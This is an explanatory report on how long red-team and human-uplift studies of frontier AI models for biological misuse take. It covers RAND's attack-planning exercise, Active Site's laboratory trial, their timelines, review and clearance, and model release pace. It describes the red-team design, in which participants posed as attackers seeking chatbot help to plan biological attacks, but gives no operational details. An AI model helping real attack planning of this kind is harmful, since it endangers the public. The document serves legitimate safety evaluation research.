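# Think-tank red-team studies and the release pace of frontier AI models

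## What is a think-tank red-team study, and why does its timing matter?

In a red-team study of artificial intelligence (AI), people play attackers to find out what harm an AI system could help them do. Typically, researchers play terrorists planning an attack with a chatbot's help, and experts then judge whether the chatbot improved the plan. Some of these studies come from think tanks, which are research organisations that study policy questions for governments and the public and are not part of the AI companies.

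These studies test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A careful study takes months, sometimes more than a year, while the companies that build frontier models release new ones several times a year. By the time a study appears, the developer has often replaced the tested model, and people have to decide how the results apply to the models now in use.

### Who runs the tests

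RAND, an American nonprofit, is the think tank that turns up most often in this field. It does much of its defence and homeland-security research through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are US research bodies that outside organisations run under long-term government contracts. Gallo (2026) explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* that such a center can see government and supplier data, some of it proprietary, that an ordinary contractor cannot, and that its contract can run for up to five years at a time. In exchange, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use its access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Of the 41 centers that existed in February 2026, 26 were laboratories and ten were study and analysis centers, the category closest to a think tank. RAND runs four centers, one for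 the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Department of Defense, and all four produce only studies and analysis.

Much of the time, RAND does not test AI models as a government contractor. Gallo points out that the ban on competing applies only to the center, not to its parent organisation. RAND houses its AI and biosecurity work in its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and reports that researchers there start much of the work themselves and donors pay for it. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested chatbots with money from gifts and RAND's own income, and without classified information. Donor money helps with timing because RAND spends it on questions too new or too urgent for its usual clients. But a donor's grant doesn't entitle researchers to see an AI company's unreleased model, so they test what the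 company will show them or what anyone can buy.

Developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others) can start testing before anyone outside has seen a model, and they decide how much to publish. Governments have set up testing institutes, chiefly in Britain and the United States. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists a joint test that the British and American institutes ran on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, before its release. These institutes have permanent teams that can test each new generation of models, whereas a think tank has typically worked on one study at a time. Commercial firms also sell testing. Signature Science (2026), for instance, designs laboratory tests of how much AI models help with biological and chemical work. Small specialist nonprofits include METR, which evaluates frontier models, SecureBio, which writes biology tests for them,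 and Active Site, which runs laboratory trials.

These groups overlap. In RAND's *Canary* project, for example, RAND and METR have partnered to evaluate models before release, with philanthropic funding. The most reliable thing think tanks offer is publication. According to RAND's *Research Integrity*, RAND puts its studies through a quality-assurance process, publishes them free and discloses who paid for them. Publication is less certain elsewhere. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners about 16 studies of how AI affects human performance. The practitioners expected three of them never to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

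### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can rerun on each new model. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical laboratory problems, which virology experts wrote and reviewed. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. A good benchmark takes a long time to write, but developers can run one quickly enough to use it between finishing a model and releasing it, a period that METR says lasts days or a few weeks. The Beam model's developers ran the 107 questions that need no pictures and included the result in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a year and a half after o3's score.

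A red-team study is less tidy, because testers probe the model, look at its responses and change their approach. In RAND's study, Mouton and colleagues gave small teams seven weeks to plan an attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and some with the internet alone, and had experts score the plans. The models dated from summer 2023 and the report from early 2024, so half a year is a reasonable rough estimate of the delay for a study of this kind. Many red-team exercises have no comparison group, and Paskov and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell what the model itself caused. RAND's study had one, and the Frontier Model Forum classifies it as both a red-team exercise and a controlled study.

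A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, usually by assigning them to the two groups at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for Active Site with 153 novices, who came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use the leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 participants with AI help completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The paper came out in February 2026. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, estimates that the whole effort took four people more than a year of full-time work. Smaller trials can also take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from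 AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial with only ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Hong and colleagues reported a null result on their main question, meaning they found no statistically detectable difference. A real difference may still exist. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the group with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

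Uplift studies and benchmarks differ less in cost than one might expect. METR puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. They differ more in how easily they can be repeated when a new model comes out. Rerunning an existing benchmark costs a fraction of what it cost to build, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, while an uplift study needs new participants. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat an uplift study every year, but not for every release.

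This would matter less if the quick tests were enough. For a while they nearly were, because a model that did worse than experts on virology questions was unlikely to teach anyone much virology. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so their scores no longer offer that reassurance. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks are no longer informative, though some harder ones still are. Quick and slow tests can also give different results for the same model. The o3 model had beaten the virologists, but access to a set of chatbots that included it did not measurably increase the share of Active Site's novices who completed the core tasks.

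### What a release is

Developers release models in families of successive versions, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed by Claude Opus 4.1. A model is superseded once its successor is out, though customers may go on using it for months.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about designing a cybersecurity experiment around a public model, then finding that it had begun to refuse far more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers who spend three months studying a model that changes like this are comparing different versions without knowing it. They can avoid this by testing a snapshot, a fixed, dated version of the model, but only if the developer provides one.

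Extra refusals like those are among the safeguards, along with filters and monitoring, that a developer adds to block harmful use. A test with safeguards on measures the product that the public gets, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what the model could do for someone who found a way around them. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters, so their result mostly reflects the models' underlying capability.

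Access also matters. A public model is one that customers can already use or download. A pre-release model has been trained but not yet released, so it is the only kind that testers can examine before the public is exposed to it. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall it or add safeguards to the copies people already have.

### How a finding falls behind

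Researchers test model N. While they analyse the results, write them up and take them through review, the developer releases N+1 and then N+2. When the study comes out, readers take it as a statement about AI today.

The Active Site trial had two weeks of laboratory work left when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and the organisers gave participants access to it. Model age is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. GPT-5 was one of the newest models in the trial, but its model age was already 195 days when the paper appeared on February 18, 2026. In December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, none of which the trial's participants used.

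The conclusion of a study with a high model age may still hold, fully or partly, for newer models. How well it holds is the study's claim currency. Hong and colleagues put "mid-2025" in their title and wrote that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Mouton and colleagues tied their finding, that access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the attack plans, to the models of summer 2023. People tend to drop such qualifiers when they repeat a finding, and Walsh (2024) was already warning in March 2024 against treating the RAND result as conclusive.

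In 2025 RAND also published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title states its conclusion. A reader who didn't know the dates of the two RAND publications would think they contradict each other. They differ partly because roughly a year of model releases separates the systems they discuss, and partly because they use different methods. Mouton and colleagues ran an experiment, while Brent and McKelvey argued from historical cases and attacked the assumptions behind existing safety assessments.

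### Which decisions lean on these studies

The EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly, as Paskov and colleagues set out. Developers have also written their own frameworks that tie precautions to evaluation results. Think-tank studies mostly serve as outside evidence that legislators and companies can weigh against the developers' own tests. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, speakers referred to the Virology Capabilities Test throughout a House committee hearing on AI and biology, and every leading developer has cited SecureBio's tests in its model documentation or risk frameworks.

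The time needed to build safeguards adds to the delay in getting evidence. METR estimates that the recent filters against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits for a trial to show danger before starting on safeguards would be unprotected during both the trial and the build, and METR advises having them ready beforehand.

Release decisions are the hardest to inform with a slow study, because developers make them in days or weeks. METR thinks a study that arrives after release can still be good enough if the company keeps control of the model, since it can tighten the safeguards later. It also thinks a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. That reasoning fails for an open-weight model. If a study finds a serious problem six months after release, the developer can change its plans for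 the next model, but the tested model stays in circulation.

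## Where do the months go in a study?

Two studies published enough dates to reconstruct most of their timelines. RAND's red-team study of biological attack planning came out in January 2024, and the Active Site laboratory trial came out in February 2026. Participants in both worked on their tasks for seven or eight weeks. RAND then took about four months to publish, and Active Site took six. Active Site's preparations also took months, and RAND's may have too, but it published no start date.

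### RAND's study, 2023 to January 2024

Mouton and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot gives would-be attackers anything useful that they couldn't already get from the internet. They wrote four scenarios, each with its own attacker: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario set out the attacker's aims and resources, the location and the people targeted. Participants had to write a plan of attack.

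Participants worked in cells of three, ideally a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew chatbots well. Three cells took each of the four scenarios, for 12 main cells in total. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned one cell to use only the internet, one to use the internet and a chatbot labelled LLM A, and one to use the internet and LLM B. They left the models' names out of the report because they didn't want readers to draw conclusions about a single product.

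Three extra cells, all with a chatbot, worked on one of the four scenarios. Two had people with operational experience but little background in biology or chatbots. The researchers added the third after noticing that the main cells were struggling to get useful help, and staffed it with people who were very good at getting answers out of chatbots.

The exercise had 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a firm that also helped design it. Each had seven calendar weeks and no more than 80 hours, or at most two weeks of full-time work. It probably took seven weeks because people were fitting it around other jobs, and Mouton and colleagues mention that members' competing deadlines and commitments affected how the cells worked.

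Eight experts then scored the plans. Four of them judged biological feasibility and four judged operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two scores into one measure of viability, using a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This favours balanced plans. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3.0, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

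The experts used a Delphi process, which collects judgments in rounds so that experts can hear each other's reasons before they commit. They scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who gave the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one who gave the highest. The others added anything still missing, and everyone scored again.

Plans from the main cells with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the 3.52 average for cells without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that big about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only cells and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan reached the range the researchers labelled satisfactory. In the debriefs, most LLM A users complained that it refused too many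 questions, and several went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking the answers.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that their design could detect a difference of about 1.0 points, and that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, or 120 cells and 360 people. Even this may be too few. The published figures imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.45 points. For a gap of 0.22 to be significant, that error would have to shrink to about a quarter of its size, which takes roughly 16 times as many cells because error falls with the square root of the sample.

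A cell's members seem to have mattered more than its chatbot. The two inexperienced extra cells got the lowest and third-lowest of the 15 scores, and the cell of chatbot specialists got the highest, 5.24. The researchers attributed that score to careful reading of academic papers, since the cell had relied little on the model. Finishing late probably helped too. The cell had started late, and by the time it finished it had missed the experts' formal scoring process, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Only four experts scored its plan.

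Mouton and colleagues don't give start and end dates for the exercise, but they quote chats from August 16, August 18 and September 22, 2023. If the main cells all worked during the same seven weeks, they started in the first half of August and finished between September 22 and early October. RAND published a preliminary report in October. In its summary of that report, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, RAND called the findings preliminary and left the operational impact to future research. RAND announced the final report on January 25, 2024, 125 days after the last quoted chat, in a post that the news site DailyAI reproduces.

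The reference list gives some dates within those 125 days. The authors checked many web sources on November 1, 2023 and one on December 20. They also cite a news article from December 30 and a preprint last revised on January 2, 2024, so they were still changing the text no more than 23 days before it came out.

### Active Site's trial, 2025 to February 2026

Active Site isn't a think tank, and a laboratory costs more and takes longer to set up than a planning exercise. Its trial is still a fair comparison because it had the same basic design as RAND's, and the organisers also had to write realistic tasks, find participants, score them fairly, and decide what was safe to publish. RAND staff, including Ella Guest, one of the 2024 report's three authors, helped with the trial's design and operations. Active Site also kept better public records, registering its plans in advance and publishing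 exact dates.

According to METR, the set-up involved designing and piloting laboratory tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. This was slow partly because nobody had run such a trial at this scale before. Four people spent more than a year on the project. If that period ended with publication, they must have started by February 2025, at least four months before the first session. METR expects later trials to go faster now that the team has learned how to run one.

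The sessions ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Hong and colleagues gave their 153 novices five tasks that together used harmless materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

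METR counted four frontier models that launched while the trial ran. The organisers gave the AI group two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the latter on August 18, when only five sessions were left. METR says adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, since most of a trial's $1.9 million cost is fixed. The two groups are still comparable, but adding models makes the result harder to interpret, because the AI group was using better models in August than in June and the trial can't separate the effect of GPT-5 from the effect of the models before it.

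Hong and colleagues report the difference and the ratio between the groups' success rates for each task, and the rates below are calculated from those. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the AI group did better.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
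| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.76 |

Cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing, is the task where AI most plausibly helped. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. AI was weakest at molecular cloning, which required participants to choose the right DNA fragments, and the models often gave wrong sequences and materials.

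The AI group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 steps. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

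The organisers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, which would have given a trial with 75 people per group a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters guessed 12% and 27%. Both sets of estimates were far too high, so the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or a longer trial next time, so a more informative version would probably have taken even longer.

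The paper came out on February 18, 2026, which was 237 days after the first session and 180 days after the last.

| Stage | RAND | Active Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Before August 2023 (start date unpublished) | By about February 2025, until June 2025 |
| Participants at work | Seven weeks, from the first half of August 2023 | June 26 to August 22, 2025 |
| Early publication | Preliminary report, October 2023 | Trial plan registered before the first session |
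| Final publication | January 25, 2024 | February 18, 2026 |
| Delay after participants' work | 125 days from the last quoted chat | 180 days from the last session |

### Preparation

Researchers have to settle their threat scenarios first, since the scenarios determine which participants, experts and equipment they need. Reusing an old set could save time, but Mouton and colleagues are wary of relying on one too heavily. They think that real attacks often differ from the predicted ones, and that a fixed list leads to defences that work only against the threats on it. They would rather widen the set each time, so researchers have to repeat some of the design work for every study.

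In a laboratory trial, the equivalent job is to turn a dangerous process into harmless tasks that test the same skills. Active Site piloted its tasks but still misjudged their difficulty. On the second day, the organisers added an easier standard for the warm-up task because so few people were passing.

Research on human participants generally needs approval from an ethics committee, which American organisations call an institutional review board. Active Site used a commercial one, Advarra, which approved the protocol and all its amendments. Researchers can pilot tasks and order equipment while the board considers the protocol, but they can't enrol anyone until it has reviewed how they will approach participants and what they will tell them. So ethics approval is one of the few stages that can hold up the whole project.

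Recruitment can overlap with the last of the piloting, but it has to finish before the sessions start. Active Site advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston, and recruited 153 people against a target of 160. Participants had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, and they needed safety training and a four-hour course on using chatbots. The organisers assigned everyone to groups in a single batch, so they couldn't start with half the participants and add the rest later. About 81% were undergraduates, who are most likely to have that much free time in the summer. A study with this design that misses the start of summer might have to wait a year.

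RAND avoided most of this by using researchers from its own staff and from Gryphon. But it had to find 45 professionals with the right mix of skills who could all spare 80 hours in the same seven weeks. METR thinks trials should move from novices to teams of experts, because some of the most serious threats involve people who already know a lot. It expects recruitment to get harder when that happens.

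### The exercise, scoring and analysis

The exercise is the hardest stage to shorten without changing what the study measures. If RAND had given its red-team cells three weeks instead of seven, it would have measured what attackers can plan in three weeks. Laboratory studies also have a biological limit, because cultured cells take days to grow regardless of staffing. Adding participants doesn't have to lengthen the exercise, though. RAND ran almost all its red-team cells side by side, and Active Site fitted 153 people into its laboratory by running morning and afternoon sessions.

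Some kinds of work can be scored during the exercise, and others only after it ends. Active Site's participants handed in samples throughout the eight weeks, and staff measured them with instruments as they came in. DNA sequencing results came back within 24 hours. RAND's experts could not start scoring until the cells had finished their plans, and then all eight experts had to be free on the same two days. Mouton and colleagues think they could have saved time, because the experts mostly agreed before they met. In future, experts could work separately and discuss only the plans on which their scores differed widely.

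Blinding protects a study's result from wishful thinking, but it also means that nobody can start comparing the groups until the data are complete. At Active Site, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before passing it on, so the staff who measured it couldn't tell whose it was. The statistician and the analysts didn't know either.

Analysts can write their code while they wait. Active Site registered its statistical plan after the trial had started but before anyone saw which group was which, and it had the analysis code ready by then too. Working out the main result would then have been quick, because it takes only one standard test on the number of people in each group who completed the core sequence.

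The work after that was probably slower. Hong and colleagues didn't publish when they unblinded the data, so nobody outside the project can say how much of the 180 days went to analysis, writing and review. But they fitted several kinds of statistical model, reconstructed how far each participant had got at each step, and studied the chat records. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 60,000 over the trial. METR lists searching long chat records for wrong advice among the problems that future trials still have to solve.

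RAND had fewer participants but did the same kind of reading. Mouton and colleagues read all the chat logs, both to understand the scores and to find outputs that might be dangerous. Without the logs and the debriefs, the RAND team would have known that LLM A made little difference to the scores, but not that it had refused so many of the questions.

### Peer review

RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022, apply when a project starts, while it is in progress, and when there is a finished product to review. The first two stages overlap with the research, so they needn't add much time. But the final review can't start until a draft is nearly complete, and the authors then have to respond to the review.

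Many people can be involved at that point. At least nine reviewed the 2024 report, which is about 25 pages long. Mouton and colleagues thank three peer reviewers: the codirector of RAND's computing and analysis center, a senior AI researcher at a social media company, and a former director of operational testing at the Department of Defense. Bruce Hoffman, a Georgetown professor and adjunct RAND researcher, also reviewed it in detail. Three managers in RAND's acquisition and technology program reviewed it and oversaw quality assurance, a senior manager gave it a final review, and a RAND vice president sent comments. The preliminary report had already been through its own management review.

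RAND doesn't say how long each of these people took, and some of them presumably read the draft at the same time. The reference list indicates that the authors were still revising in January, so any final approval, editing and production after that took at most about 23 days. Most of the four months must have gone to scoring, analysis, writing and earlier rounds of review.

Active Site released its paper as a preprint, so it didn't have to wait for journal peer review, which often takes months. Six colleagues commented on the manuscript. The advance registration also lets readers do some of a peer reviewer's checking by comparing the analysis with the plan. For example, they can see that the test of the core tasks was planned but the pooled estimate of 1.4 was not.

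### Clearance

These studies need a check that the report itself won't help an attacker. Mouton and colleagues say they kept strict security throughout, and when they quoted chats, they removed details of how participants had got the answers. Active Site had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Its members already knew the project when the paper was ready, but they still had to see the text before they could approve it.

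Defence-related work also has to go through prepublication review, in which the US Department of Defense checks a text for classified and other protected information before release. It also checks that official material doesn't conflict with government policy. RAND's 2023 study was unclassified and privately funded, so its case differed from that of a study done for the Pentagon. But the rule can apply to people as well as projects. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review's *Frequently Asked Questions for Department of Defense Prepublication Security and Policy Reviews* includes current and former contractors who have had access to defence information or facilities among those who must submit their work. The office interprets "DoD information" broadly enough to include any work on national security issues. A think-tank researcher with past defence contracts could well fall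 under the rule, even when a donor is paying for the study.

The Department of Defense publishes the minimum notice that authors have to give. Its *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) covers official material, which would include a study done for the department. Its *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) covers what current and former staff write as private citizens. The memorandum was due to expire in November 2025, when the department planned to have an updated policy in place.

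| Type of text | Official material (2014) | Private writing by current and former staff (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches and briefings | 5 working days | 5 working days |
| Papers and articles | 10 working days | 15 working days |
| Technical papers | 15 working days | 20 working days |
| Books and manuscripts | 30 working days | 120 working days |

A red-team report would probably count as a paper or a technical paper, so the minimum review time is two to four weeks. That is short compared with the other stages, but review can take much longer because several offices may have an interest in the text and each can ask to see it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *88 ABW/PA Security and Policy Review* calls for at least 10 duty days for a local review and up to 60 if the text has to go to a higher headquarters or another agency. For unofficial work, the Defense Intelligence Agency's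 *PrePublication Review* gives estimates of up to 15 business days for an article and 30 to 90 for long or complex manuscripts.

Books take longer to review. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review warns that book-length reviews are taking several months because it has received more submissions. The 2024 memorandum also has a procedure for private works whose review runs past 240 business days, or about 11 months, which suggests that some reviews take that long. A general or an official of similar rank has to justify the delay in writing and estimate when the review will end.

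Authors can't save much time by starting the review early. For official material, the department accepts only the full and final text and may return a draft without reading it. Contractors can't sign the submission form, so a government official has to approve the text first, and the sponsoring office has to check it before it is submitted. The review office advises authors not to show the text to a publisher or anyone else until the review is over. A think tank that follows this advice has to get clearance before it sends the report to outside peer reviewers, unless those reviewers are authorised to see the material. If the peer reviewers then ask for a substantive change, the think tank normally has to submit the report again.

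## How far behind the newest models are published studies?

Judging by the few studies with verifiable dates, the models in a think-tank study are usually five to eighteen months old at publication. The leading developers have lately released a stronger model about every two months, so several successors are normally out by then.

### A rough calculation

Model age at publication has three parts:

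model age = wait before testing + testing and scoring + writing, review and clearance

Dividing by the usual gap between releases gives a rough count of the newer models:

successors ≈ model age ÷ days between releases

If a team starts testing 60 days after a model's release, spends 90 days on the exercise and scoring, and takes another 125 days to write, review and clear the report, the model is 275 days old at publication. If its developer releases a new model every 90 days, three successors are already out. These numbers are illustrative, but the 125 days is RAND's actual delay between its 2023 exercise and publication. Some of that delay went to scoring, which the 90 days already include, so the total may be slightly high.

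Writing, review and clearance take up 45% of the model age, the largest share. Halving that time would cut the model age to about 212 days, or 2.4 releases. Halving the testing time would cut it to 230 days, and halving the wait would cut it to 245.

The gap between releases, which the team can't control, matters more than any of these. With a new model every 60 days, the same study would be 4.6 releases behind. To get back to three, the team would have to finish everything within about 180 days of the tested model's release. That would mean cutting 95 days, more than the whole exercise takes in this example.

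The wait before testing varies most. Preparation adds to it only if the team has to choose its model first. Active Site's months of preparation didn't add to the age of GPT-5, because the organisers added the model mid-trial. GPT-5 was 195 days old when the study was published, and 180 of those days came after the last session. Researchers can also pick an older model, and a team that picks a year-old one adds 365 days before doing any work.

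### How often new models come out

The table lists each model that became Anthropic's strongest generally available model between August 2025 and September 2026, next to OpenAI's main releases in the same period.

| Anthropic | Released | OpenAI | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 |
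| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 |

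The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. For OpenAI, the news site 9to5Mac gives the order of the early GPT-5 models, and *AI Model Tracker* (2026) dates GPT-5.4. Quartz (2026) reported GPT-5.5, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra.

Each company released seven successors in 392 days, or one every 56 days on average. Together they released a new top model every 28 days. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built mainly for coding, OpenAI's average rises to 65 days, still much shorter than the 90 in the example above. With a new model every 56 days, a 275-day-old model has about five successors.

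The time between releases varies widely. According to a longer list of Claude releases on endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long companies support their software, the gaps between Anthropic's successive strongest models since February 2025 have ranged from 12 to 87 days, with a median of about 70. If smaller and cheaper models are included, Anthropic has released a model about every 37 days. Google has been a little slower, releasing Gemini 3 in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, though the Flash models are its lighter line.

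Releases also tend to come in bunches. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on forecasts of human-level AI, lists major releases from four laboratories within 25 days: xAI's Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025, Gemini 3 a day later, Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. Each briefly led on capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. A study that finished testing on November 16 would have missed all four, but could have included them by finishing a month later.

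Sarma and colleagues didn't test any models, but they had language models write most of their report's first draft, and they noted that those models had been updated or superseded by the time of publication. On February 5, 2026, while the report was in peer review, Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models within minutes of each other.

A model's release date can be unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on June 26, 13 days before the general release, and GPT-6 Astra went first to customers in a program called Daybreak. A think tank without early access has to wait, but for these models the wait was days or a couple of weeks, which is short compared with the rest of the lag before publication. Access is also sometimes interrupted. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on July 1, so a team testing it that June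 would have lost almost three weeks. Some updates have no launch. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind its "chat-latest" label on June 24, 2026. That label points to whichever fast model ChatGPT is currently using.

### The age of the models in RAND's studies

Three RAND publications include enough dates to work out how old their models were: Mouton and colleagues' 2024 study of attack planning, Brent and McKelvey's paper, and *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The automated grading report used software to grade 11 models' answers about biology and found GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus strongest.

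Two of the three studies first came out as drafts under the same authors' names, and RAND published a preliminary version of the third, so the table gives two ages for each. The table also includes the Active Site trial for comparison.

| Study | Model and release date | Age in the earlier version | Age in the final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues, attack planning | Two unnamed models, summer 2023 | At least 46 days (October 2023) | At least 162 days (January 25, 2024) |
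| Persaud and colleagues, automated grading | Claude 3 Opus, March 4, 2024 | At least 303 days (2025) | 465 days (June 12, 2025) |
| Persaud and colleagues, automated grading | GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | At least 659 days (2025) | 821 days (June 12, 2025) |
| Brent and McKelvey | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), October 22, 2024 | 233 days (June 12, 2025) | 435 days (December 31, 2025) |
| Hong and colleagues, Active Site trial | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | None | 195 days (February 18, 2026) |

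The first row gives minimum ages because Mouton and colleagues withheld the models' names. These ages are based on the assumption that both models were out by August 16, 2023, the date of the first chat they quoted. The minimum ages for the grading report are based on the assumption that the working paper came out on January 1, 2025.

The ages for the grading report are those of its two top scorers, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so another of the 11 models may have been newer. But Persaud and colleagues found that scores rose with general reasoning ability, so those two would probably not have scored highest if the 11 had included the best models of early 2025. The team probably either did its testing well before June 2025 or chose older models. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and, three weeks before the report, Claude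 Opus 4.

Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) shows how much a preprint can shorten the delay. They talked to three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They posted the preprint on the day RAND published the grading report, and the version in RAND's Expert Insights series followed 202 days later. By June, Anthropic had released two models stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by the end of December it had released five. Preprint readers therefore got the same argument when the models were about half as old.

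The earlier calculation would give about eight successors by December (435 ÷ 56 = 7.8). The actual number is lower because releases came more slowly at first. Anthropic took 125 days to go from the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Early versions, though, help only the people who find them. Someone who first saw the paper in January 2026 would have read "Published Dec 31, 2025" above a title about "contemporary" models. Anthropic had retired one of those models 64 days before that date, so requests to it through Anthropic's own service no longer worked.

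Slow publication also leaves less time to repeat a study before the model is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company announced Claude 3 Opus's retirement on June 30, 2025, 18 days after the grading report came out. The model went offline in January 2026, so other researchers had less than seven months to rerun the RAND test on it. Newer Claude models have had shorter periods between release and retirement, about a year each for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, according to endoflife.date. If a study of such a model takes more than a year to appear, nobody can check its results through Anthropic's service, although the company says it will preserve the models and may make some available again.

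### Audits of academic papers

Researchers have also measured the delay across large numbers of academic papers. These audits are more systematic than a handful of RAND studies, but they measure different things, and each has a weakness that affects its main figure.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) covers 40 papers and reports that tested named AI models and appeared between July 18, 2025 and July 17, 2026. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days at publication. Half fell between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939. One paper appeared three days after its journal accepted it, but its newest model was still about 287 days old.

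The 25 journal articles had a median model age of 395 days, compared with 56 days for the 14 preprints. But some preprints also covered old models: in three posted on July 15, 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

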